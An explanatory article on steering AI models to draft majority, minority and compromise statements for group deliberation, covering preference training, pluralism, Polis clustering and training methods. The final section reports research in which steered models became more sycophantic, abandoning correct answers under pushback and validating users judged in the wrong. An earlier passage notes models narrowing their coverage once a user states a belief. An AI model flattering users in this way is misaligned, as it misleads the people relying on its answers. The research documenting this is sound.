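# Steering an AI model to write majority, minority and compromise answers for group deliberation

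## What majority, minority and compromise versions are for

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write several answers to the same contested question. An organiser can ask for the answer most people in a group would give, the answer a minority would give, and a compromise that both camps might accept. Each of these answers is called a version. Steering means making the model answer from a specified viewpoint by wording the request (the prompt) to ask for it, training the model further, or changing its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The group compares the versions and chooses, amends or rejects them. The likely users are citizens' assemblies (panels of residents drawn by lot to advise on a public decision), public bodies running consultations, and organisations such as unions or cooperatives that have to settle their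 own policies.

Suppose a town asks one hundred residents whether to close the high street to cars. Sixty want full closure, thirty want the street kept open, and ten want closure with access for people with limited mobility. The majority view is the position that more than half of the people consulted hold, here full closure. The other two positions are minority views because fewer than half hold them, and the people who hold them need not belong to any demographic minority.

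A compromise version is a single statement written to be acceptable to people who disagree, even if it is nobody's first choice. It might propose closing the high street from ten until six, with passes for disabled drivers. The ten residents' position is their first choice, and nobody wrote it to win over the thirty, so it isn't a compromise version even though it lies between the positions of the two larger camps.

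### How a model comes to have a default answer

If someone asks the high-street question without naming a viewpoint, the model's training determines how it answers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing by many people. In *Position*, a roadmap for building models that can represent diverse values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out that this objective pushes a model to give each answer about as often as the writers of its training text gave it.

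Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. They first train it to imitate good sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then collect and pool human judgements about which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the pooled judgements to train a reward model that predicts how well people will like a reply. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common alternative with the same goal but no separate reward model.

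Pooling gives the commonest preference far more than its share. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived the ideal end point of this training:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability before preference training, p(y) is the share of raters who like y best, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each share to a power between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

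The same formula can be applied to the high street example, assuming that the raters divide as the residents do and that the model starts out giving the three answers equally often. At β = 0.1, the trained model would recommend full closure about 99.9% of the time, keeping the street open about once in a thousand replies, and closure with access about once in sixty million. Real training stops short of this optimum, and few raters will have judged a question about a high street. Some of the sharpening is also useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this was probably noise rather than a conflict of values.

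Measurements on real models mostly go in the direction the theory predicts. Sorensen and colleagues compared models from 2023 and 2024 before and after this later training, and nearly all moved further from the spread of answers that people give in surveys. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 would be a perfect match. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety stage by stage in Olmo 3, whose developers publish the intermediate models. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully trained lines ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety. The line trained on the worked reasoning of only two other models lost 62% during supervised fine-tuning, against 38% for the line with more varied material,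 so the training data seems to matter as much as the method. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, the first line lost 78%. Its answers there still contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether that reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

Models do not always narrow the range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the human ones they should match.

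A narrow default would matter little if users could always override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they can. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and checked during training whether each model could still answer from the opposite side on request. All began highly steerable and became steadily less so. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also failed to identify which answer matched the requested view. A little extra training on that recognition task brought Llama-3.1 from near zero back to over 90% on both recognition and steering, and largely left its new default in place. Recognition and steerability fell and recovered together, but this does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of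 steerability. Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided on purpose, which commercial developers do not do, so the experiment demonstrates a risk but gives little evidence of its size in products people use. It does establish that a model's default and its steerability are separate properties, so an organiser has to check steerability directly.

### Three forms of pluralism

A town that wants a model to "represent everyone" could mean several things. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), illustrates them with a question about car-free streets much like the one here.

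Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public treats as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They allow further restrictions, for instance on safety grounds. An Overton-pluralistic reply about the high street contains all three positions, and the ten residents' view counts as much as the view of the sixty. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues score a reply by the share of viewpoints whose holders, on average, feel that it mostly represents them. A reply that argued only for full closure, and satisfied only the sixty, would score one third, or 0.60 in their weighted variant, which counts each viewpoint by its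 number of holders.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whichever viewpoint the user specifies. If the organiser asks for the position of residents who put access for people with limited mobility first, the model has to argue from that priority and reach the conclusion it supports. Wu and Bodhwani stress that it isn't enough for the answer to change, since a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype.

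Under distributional pluralism, the model gives different answers in the same proportions as a reference population, meaning the people whose actual opinions are used to judge whether the output is accurate. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time. Someone who asked such a model the high-street question in a hundred new conversations would get about sixty replies for full closure, thirty for keeping the street open and ten for closure with access. That helps a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but a resident who asks once gets one view and no sign of the others.

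A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested Llama 2 on controversial yes-or-no questions. Before the later stages of training, it mostly answered "yes" or "no", and its answers varied between attempts. The chat version gave both sides nearly every time. They argue that training gathered the useful variety into single, longer answers and removed little of it. This is the main evidence against the narrowing described above, though it comes from small 2023 models and questions with only two sides.

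### Where the versions fit

Majority and minority versions both need steerable pluralism. An organiser can't rely on the model's default answer for the majority version, because the majority among a developer's raters is not the majority in the town. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and put the same everyday prompts to 21 models. In English, the models' answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found something similar with 1,208 Americans and eight models from 2024 and 2025. Seven of the eight scored lower on the weighted measure than a hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest camp on each question. Part of that gap may be noise, since large camps disagree among themselves about whether a text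 represents them. Still, an organiser who wants the case for full closure as the sixty would put it should ask for it explicitly, then check its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what people who hold the view say and endorse. A common failure is flattening, which makes the members of a group sound more alike than they are.

Writing a compromise version requires a rule for combining views, and the choice of rule can change the result. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of such rules, called welfare functions. A number, α, sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. At α = 0, the rule takes the plain average of everyone's ratings. At α = 1, it takes the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very low ratings. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

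Take invented ratings between 0 and 1 for two drafts about the high street:

| | The 60 (full closure) | The 30 (keep open) | The 10 (closure with access) | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest rating (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Closure from ten until six, with passes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

The plain average selects full closure, and the other two rules select the compromise. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, applies its rule to predictions of how each participant would rank the drafts.

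The set of versions as a whole, the slate, needs coverage, which is Overton pluralism again. Sorensen and colleagues define it for a set of responses as well as for a single reply, so three one-sided texts can meet this definition together even if none does alone. Proportional rules for choosing a slate also take account of how many people hold each view. Running the same prompt repeatedly is a poor way to get coverage. When Zhang and colleagues drew four independent answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they told a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values".

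Distributional pluralism plays the smallest role here, because the organiser has already counted the residents and can print 60, 30 and 10 beside the versions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has, to counter false balance, the impression that all positions are equally common or equally well founded.

### Versions, summaries and persuasive messages

A summary of the high-street debate reports that some residents worry about trade and others about air quality, and readers judge it by whether it is complete and fair. A version states one position as its holders would put it, and ends in a proposal that a group can vote on or amend. A persuasive message may use the same arguments, but its writer selects them for their effect on people who disagree, and it succeeds when those people change their minds. A minority version succeeds when the thirty residents recognise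 it as theirs, even if it persuades nobody else.

The texts differ in purpose and in the test each has to pass, so the difference can disappear in practice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with a language model shifted people's political attitudes, in one case without any intent to persuade. A resident who reads only the version for full closure has in effect read a campaign leaflet, so there is good reason to label every version and show them together. Developers do not rule out one-sided writing as such. Under OpenAI's published rules, for example, its models should generally fulfil requests from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

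### Why not one neutral answer?

The best evidence for a single neutral answer comes from Stray and colleagues. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate responses written by GPT 5.4 on 20 divisive issues. These included one-sided responses and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the balanced response averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. A one-sided response scored about 0.75 with the side it favoured and below 0.5 with the other. On average, readers rated the balanced response less than 10% lower than the one that favoured their side. One balanced answer looks better for someone who wants to understand an issue.

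The residents have to make a decision, though, and a text that ends by acknowledging trade-offs gives them nothing to adopt. A format with one paragraph for each of two sides also has no obvious place for the ten who want closure with access. Their view would probably go in the "for" paragraph, where their condition could easily get lost. Averages also hide some hard cases. On abortion, the balanced response reduced approval among conservatives by 26%, which Stray and colleagues attribute to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. These readers may not like a slate any better.

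Neutrality is also hard to define. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that an answer that looks neutral from one political position can look biased from another, so neutrality is at best a matter of degree. An answer can also seem neutral because it leaves things out. The models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered an average of 39% of the viewpoints on a question, and even the best replies of all eight models together covered only 69%. Across the seven models with both measures, those that people judged less politically slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a bland centrist reply offends nobody and leaves out minority views.

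A supposedly neutral answer can also change depending on who asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A council officer who mentions in her prompt that she favours closure may therefore get a narrower overview, and the residents who read it would have no way of knowing. Separate versions with their viewpoints printed at the top make such a slant easier to spot. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints should get a version, and Ziems and colleagues warn that whoever sets the bounds of acceptable opinion may silence people at the margins.

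## Deciding whose views count and who is in the minority

Before choosing which viewpoints get a version, an organiser has to decide whose opinions the versions should reflect, how to collect those opinions, and how to sort them into positions. Changing any of these decisions can change who is in the minority.

### Naming the population

If the hundred residents in the high-street example are an assembly that will settle the question among themselves, they are the whole reference population, and sixty votes for full closure is an exact count. If the council instead treats them as a sample of, say, 20,000 adults in the town, the sixty votes provide an estimate, and the answer written for supporters of full closure has to fit thousands of people who never took part. Both populations exclude children and traders who live elsewhere, although the closure would affect them. Statistics can't settle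 whether to include these groups, so the council has to decide and publish its decision.

Wu and Bodhwani, whose survey covers work available up to October 2026, treat the choice of population as part of any claim of representation. Nobody can test the statement "this version represents supporters of closure" until someone says which supporters. Assembly members, all adults in the town and residents under thirty may each judge the same text differently. A model can also match a whole population on average and still misrepresent groups within it, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the organiser doesn't specify the population before seeing the results, they can pick whichever group liked the version best.

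Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real population, country or social group to measure it against. Many of the others had different aims, so the omission is not necessarily a failing. But readers can't assume that a paper that calls its method "pluralistic" has defined a population.

### Collecting the opinions

Each way of collecting opinions rests on an assumption about how the answers represent the population, and *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) sets out these assumptions. An opinion poll relies on a small random sample having similar views to everyone else, and on the organiser having thought of the right answers. If the form offers only "close" and "keep open", the ten residents who want closure with access will probably tick "close", and the council will report two positions, 70 to 30. In a deliberative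 poll, a random sample learns about the issue and discusses it before answering. Their opinions are more considered, but the options are still fixed, and the result describes what the town would think if everyone had done the same.

Voting on statements lets participants set the options. On Polis, an open-source consultation platform, people write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. One of the ten could put "close it, but let disabled drivers through" to everyone else. The main weakness is missing votes. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with 100 or more participants. Where there were too many statements to finish, the median participant voted on 15% of those available. The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, say in *Polis* (2021) that it needs at least dozens of people and tens of comments,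 and that narrow yes-or-no questions suit it badly. A council using it would do better to ask what should change on the high street than whether to close it.

Free text lets residents answer most freely, and it gives a model the reasons it will need to write a convincing version of their views. Polis' developers object in its *Overview* that nobody can tell from a mass of comments whether a view is the majority's. The council can avoid much of this difficulty by asking residents to choose a position or write in another, and then explain it in their own words.

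### Five ways to define a minority

The simplest definition of a minority is by stance, and by that definition the thirty and the ten are both minorities. It suits the task because each version has to argue for a position, but it ignores people's reasons. A shopkeeper who fears for her trade and a man who drives his mother to the chemist both belong to the thirty, but a version built on the shopkeeper's argument would leave out his reason. Who counts as a minority also depends on how finely the organiser divides the positions, as the two-option form shows.

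A demographic definition groups people by who they are. Suppose that fifteen of the hundred residents have limited mobility, and that seven of them want closure with access, five want the street kept open and three want full closure. The council can count them to check whether a group with a lot at stake took part and whether its answers differ from other people's. But a single "disabled residents' version" arguing for closure with access would misrepresent eight of the fifteen, and three of the ten residents who want that option are not disabled. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using such labels to define and audit a population, but warn against assuming that a group has one characteristic view.

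Clustering, the method used on Polis, groups people who vote alike across many statements. It can reveal an alliance that nobody thought to ask about in a survey, such as residents from both sides of the closure debate who distrust the council's traffic figures. But it could easily miss the ten. If they vote with the sixty on air quality, noise and buses, and differ only on the statement about passes, clustering will probably put them in the same group as the sixty.

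Another approach is to ask people whether they feel outnumbered. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes their lives. It also asked whether each person's opinion differed "from that of most people in the U.S.", and counted only those who answered yes as a minority. This catches people who may hold back in a discussion, however many others share their view, but it is a poor guide to how many do. One person who felt outnumbered had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, as had many others. In the town, a supporter of full closure who works among shopkeepers might answer yes, while one of the ten might assume that everybody agrees with her.

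The same researchers also used text embeddings to look for unusual reasoning. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers could treat each answer's list as a point in space and measure how crowded the area around it was. On tariffs, they first separated the answers by stance. Within each stance, they compared the crowding around each answer with the crowding around its twenty nearest neighbours, and marked the most isolated tenth. One of these answers was in favour of tariffs on the grounds that they restart conversations about race.

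In the high street example, this method might pick out a resident who wants closure so that she can hear the church bells. It would miss lost trade, the most common argument among the thirty residents who oppose closure, even though the other seventy reject their conclusion. It also marks a tenth of the answers however similar they all are, and it needs many answers because a group of ten can't supply the twenty neighbours the method looks for.

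These definitions are poor substitutes for one another. In the American study, the people who felt outnumbered were largely not the people with unusual reasoning. Stance is the sensible starting point for writing versions, and the other four definitions work better as checks, for example on whether the version for the thirty reflects the view of the man who drives his mother to the chemist.

### Does clustering find groups or create them?

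Polis software chooses the number of opinion groups in a consultation, though reports often lead with that number as if it were a fact about the public. Small and colleagues describe the procedure. The software arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each blank with the average vote on that statement and generally drops people with fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and places everyone on a flat map. Next, k-means clustering divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn, putting each person with the nearest group centre. The software keeps the number of groups that best combines similarity within groups with difference between them.

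The best evidence that clustering finds real groups comes from a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about the ride-hailing company Uber. The 1,238 participants who remained after filtering divided into a group for Uber and a group against it. This division matches a conflict that plainly existed outside the software, and the votes also showed that both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Even so, the two directions on the map accounted for only about 28% of the variation in the votes.

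Gelauff provides the strongest evidence on the other side. The software always divides people into at least two groups, even in a town that broadly agrees. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had exactly two, and we can't tell from the data how many of those were one group split in two. When he recomputed the number from the final votes, using the software's range of two to five, he got the same number in 70 of 112 conversations, more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. The live system starts each update from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order the votes arrived in. The exported data doesn't include those earlier steps, and Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct.

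The software also influences which votes it receives. Since 2018, the version that Gelauff studied has favoured statements that separate participants on the map and that many people support, except for a period in 2025 and 2026 when a bug interfered. After ten votes, a statement that everyone backed is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone rejected, other things being equal. If a few early participants pass on a statement, it can stay out of sight for a long time. If the first residents to see the statement about passes for disabled drivers have no opinion on it, most of the ten may never get to vote on it, and the software would then give them the average vote on the point that sets them apart.

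In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) adds that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of the group that supposedly describes them. He suggests "fair clustering" methods, which aim to represent individuals better.

A more fundamental objection comes from linguistic anthropology. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) focuses mainly on what Polis calls consensus, meaning statements that draw agreement across the groups. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that it had given up on Polis after one trial because Polis reported consensus among statements with "no substantive connections" between them. Polis analyses votes, not the content of the statements. Connor argues that its developers treat agreement as a pattern already present in the data, whereas the association believed that people create it by talking to one another.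 Her argument also applies to the groups, since the members of a cluster may never have met or recognised a common position. However, her evidence of dissatisfied users is thin, because she found no other public complaint like this one.

Connor reports that nobody from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, responded to her attempts to contact them. The project concedes part of her point in its general documentation, which does not address her article. On its page *Opinion Groups*, it says there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, but admits that the method can find only a limited range of patterns. On a companion page, *Opinion Group*, the project adds that an organiser could define groups without any algorithm, for example by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. Small and colleagues had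 themselves warned in 2021 that measuring social life can make the chosen dimensions seem more real than they are.

The evidence supports a position between the two camps. The differences in voting are real, but the number of groups and the borders between them depend partly on the software's settings. An organiser can test how much by rerunning the analysis after voting closes, as Gelauff recommends, with different numbers of groups, including one. It also helps to report more than the number of groups. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, measure how far apart the groups are, how cohesive each one is and how equal they are in size. If the groups are loose and close together, a council has little reason to write a version for each.

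### How much can ten people tell you?

If the hundred residents are a random sample of the town, chance alone limits what the council can learn from each camp. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who give a certain answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest for an even split. Suppose the council shows each camp a draft of its own version and half of the camp approves:

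| People asked | Margin of error | Plausible approval among everyone in town with that view |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±13 points | 37% to 63% |
| 30 | ±18 points | 32% to 68% |
| 10 | ±31 points | 19% to 81% |

Ten people are too few for the council to tell whether most holders of the view would accept or reject a version of it. The sizes of the camps are uncertain too. Support for full closure, at 60 in 100, has a margin of error of just under ten points, so it only just qualifies as the majority view in the town. The true share who want closure with access could be from about 5% to 18%. A view held by 2% of the town has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample.

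To test the access version as precisely as the one for full closure, the council would need about sixty people who hold that view, which means a random sample of around 600 residents. It would be cheaper to recruit extra people from the small camp and give them less weight when estimating the town's overall split. Dividing the sample further makes estimates less precise, since a category such as "women over 65 with limited mobility" might contain two people. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to publish the number of people in each group and the uncertainty. They accept statistical methods that use information from other groups to make a small group's estimate more stable, if the researchers state their assumptions.

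All these margins apply only if participants are selected at random. If the council recruits through a cycling club's newsletter, the error could be much larger, and recruiting more people through the same newsletter would not reduce it.

### Views from participants and views from the model

A language model can supply a plausible case for keeping the street open without reading anything from the thirty, because its training text contains many similar arguments. An experiment in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) illustrates the risk. Researchers asked Claude to summarise residents' comments from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then write statements likely to win consensus. Connor compared the results with the statements that residents had backed. Claude produced general sentiments such as "Our differences make us stronger." The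 residents wanted cheaper internet and better traffic flow on Scottsville Road. They also agreed, by 509 to 23, that officials with a stake in a project should abstain from voting on it.

Connor attributes the wording partly to Claude's training data. The method also made such wording more likely because Claude worked from its own summary, which had already dropped street and company names. The researchers never asked residents about the statements, and the model dates from 2023. A current model given the original comments might do much better. A version presented as the view of the thirty should draw on what they wrote, and any figure printed beside it has to come from counting real people. Asking a model to play a hundred invented residents doesn't produce such a figure because, as Wu and Bodhwani put it, a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent.

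Views that a model draws from its training are easier to defend as suggestions. Residents can't choose a position that nobody has put to them, so a council could ask a model for possible positions before writing the survey, and again afterwards to look for gaps. If the model suggests closing the street only at weekends, the council can put the idea to residents and write an answer for it if some of them adopt it. Until then, the idea needs a label saying it came from the model.

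Organisers already do something similar by hand. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, they wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened. Participants disagreed in 29% of their votes on these statements, compared with 17% of their votes on other participants' statements. Organisers may have been provocative on purpose, so the gap doesn't prove that they misjudged opinion, but it is a good reason to record who wrote each statement.

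A council may also give the ten as much space as the sixty, or seek out arguments that residents rarely made. Wu and Bodhwani consider this as defensible as reproducing the town's actual proportions, as long as the organiser says which aim the versions are meant to serve.

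## Steering one model to state a given view

Once the council knows that thirty residents want the high street kept open, it needs a model to argue their case as they would. The ways to steer the model differ mostly in the resources and access they require. Prompting costs almost nothing and works with any chatbot. Training needs data, computing time, and either the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or a developer's fine-tuning service. Altering the activations takes little computing time, but the council must be able to run the model on its own machines.

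### A label or a biography

The cheapest prompt names a group or a position and leaves the rest to what the model learned in training. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), for example, used the single line "Respond as an American conservative Republican." A label prompt for the thirty might read:

> Answer as a resident who opposes closing the high street to cars. In 150 words, say what the council should do and why.

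A current model will write a fluent paragraph in seconds, probably about lost trade. It may add an argument about ambulances that no resident made, and it has no information about the man who drives his mother to the chemist.

Labels work less well when they name a demographic group and leave the model to infer the opinion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the answers of simulated personas with a survey of real people. On average, the share of a demographic group taking a given position differed by 29 percentage points between the personas and the survey. Where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that label prompts also understate the differences within groups.

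A longer biography may not help. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from data about people's behaviour in other settings, but these rarely beat a label with a single attribute. One main cause was that the method often inferred people's demographics incorrectly. The personas did much better when the researchers supplied the correct demographics.

The prompt for the thirty avoids the worst of these errors because it gives the model their conclusion, but the model still has to invent their reasons.

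### Residents' own words

The council can supply the reasons too, by pasting in what the thirty wrote when they explained their choice:

> Below are 30 numbered statements from residents who want the high street kept open to cars. Write the case for their position in 150 words, ending with one proposal to the council. Use only reasons that appear in the statements. Start with the reason that most people gave, and give every other reason at least a clause, even if only one person gave it. Do not add figures, quotations or names. After the text, list the numbers of the statements behind each sentence.
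>
> 1. "Half my customers park outside. If they can't, they'll go to the retail park."
> 2. "I drive my mother to the chemist every week. She can't walk there from the car park."
> 3. (and so on, to 30)

The extra work is collecting the statements and removing anything that identifies their writers. A council officer can use the list of numbers to check each sentence against its sources. The council should decide openly on the instruction about rare reasons. Keeping only reasons given by three or more people would make the text tidier but might leave out the man and his mother.

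Wu and Bodhwani consider observed judgements like these stronger evidence than a label. Models typically fail by relying on their own assumptions instead of the material they are given. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measured this by giving models examples, often one person's earlier answers, and asking them to predict the next one. They compared Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, it improved accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. The researchers suspect that the training leaves models with strong expectations that a few examples can't change.

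The loss was often small. Average accuracy fell from about 42% to 40% when the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. These were also fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and guessing a stranger's next answer is harder than writing up thirty explicit statements. For a single local question, it makes sense to start with the prompt that uses residents' own words.

### A written value profile

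Pasting in statements works less well if there are thousands of them, or if the council wants to know what the same people would think of a new proposal, such as charging for Sunday parking. An alternative is a value profile, a short description of what a person cares about. One model writes the profile from the person's past judgements, and a second model uses it to predict or draft an answer. The shopkeeper's might read: "Puts the survival of small local businesses first. Accepts limits on traffic if customers can still park nearby." She can read and correct this profile, which she could not do with a list of numbers.

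Sorensen (2025) reports in his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, that such profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the judgements they summarised. Groups based on these profiles predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

Each profile takes only a few calls to a model, but it needs a record of past judgements, which an assembly that has answered only one question doesn't have. A profile also loses detail. "Values independence for older people" fairly summarises the man's view but omits the chemist. Parappan and Henao (2026) add in *Labels have Human Values* that methods built around individual raters extend poorly to people outside the data. And a profile can predict someone's answers without describing values they would recognise, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking such interpretations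 with people.

### Training on a group's answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs questions paired with replies that take the group's side. For each question x, the trainer adjusts the model to make the chosen reply, y⁺, more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

L_SFT = −log π(y⁺ | x)

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model gives y⁺ in answer to x. The loss reaches zero when that probability reaches 1. Nothing in the formula keeps the model close to its starting point, so its tone and behaviour can drift along with its opinions.

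DPO also needs a rejected reply, y⁻, for each question. Its loss follows from the ideal end point of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Dierking and colleagues set out in its general form. If r(y) is the reward for a reply, the ideal model gives that reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is again the original model and β the strength of the penalty. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

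r(y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given question. DPO assumes that the chance of someone preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model, and the loss for each pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

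Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes a text for keeping the street open ten times as probable as before, and a text for closing it a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49 with β at 0.1. Because the formula compares each probability with the original model's, it limits drift more than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Thirteen American groups, three methods

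In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues compared both kinds of training with a persona prompt. They steered four small open models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3) towards 13 US groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. Using all three methods for each model and group produced 156 steered models.

The opinions came from OpinionQA, a collection of questions and individual answers from Pew Research surveys in the United States. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote each question as a message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. Each training pair for a group had a chosen reply, which argued for the group's most common answer, and a rejected reply, which argued for a different one. The researchers trained only on questions where the groups being compared differed. Each group had between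 13,500 and 28,170 pairs, and each training run took at most three hours on one graphics processor.

They then tested the models on 265 new questions by checking which of the prepared replies each model found most probable. On the questions where groups' most common answers differed, the results were:

| Method | Match with the target group's most common answer | Match with that answer by models steered to another group |
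|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Under DPO only the first column rose, so the models had learned something specific to each group. If training had only taught them to pick popular answers, both columns would have risen. Over all 265 questions, including those where groups agreed, DPO raised the average rate of matching a group's most common answer from 40% to 47%, still less than half.

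The persona prompt's weak result isn't strong evidence against prompting. The prompt stated that the user belonged to the group but didn't instruct the model to answer as a member. It also contained only one label, whereas the trained models had thousands of examples. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a lower limit on what a label can do.

The same amount of training helped some groups more than others, so an organiser who puts equal effort into each version may get versions of unequal quality. With DPO, the match for Democrats rose from 40% to 53%, and for Republicans from 35% to 42%, which roughly doubled the gap between them. Women went from 39% to 48% and overtook men, who went from 41% to 44%. People who had never married gained 3.6 points more than people who were married or living with a partner. The differences by education and income were too small to separate from chance.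 The parties may differ because the models already leaned left and so had to change more to give Republican answers, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### Changes in sycophancy

Zhao and colleagues also used seven measures, on material unrelated to the survey, to check whether steering changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree too much with the user. In one set of tests, the user hinted at a wrong answer to a factual question, or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" In another, the models replied to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had already judged these people to be in the wrong. A separate model rated how much each reply validated the writer, accepted the writer's account and avoided a plain judgement.

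The changes after DPO depended on whose answers the models were trained on. Models trained on Democrats' answers switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 10% of the challenged questions, compared with 13% for models trained on Republicans' answers. The Democrat-trained models also validated the Reddit writers more, scoring 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the Republican-trained models scored 2.7. Validation was higher than in the original models for three of the four Democrat-trained models and lower for all four Republican-trained ones.

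DPO looks like a better form of training than supervised fine-tuning. It achieved the larger gain in opinion match in 83% of the paired comparisons and generally changed the models' other behaviour less. When the user pushed a false belief, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, 5.1 after DPO and 4.1 with the persona prompt. Supervised fine-tuning also made all 52 of its models blunter, by an average of more than a point on the five-point scale.

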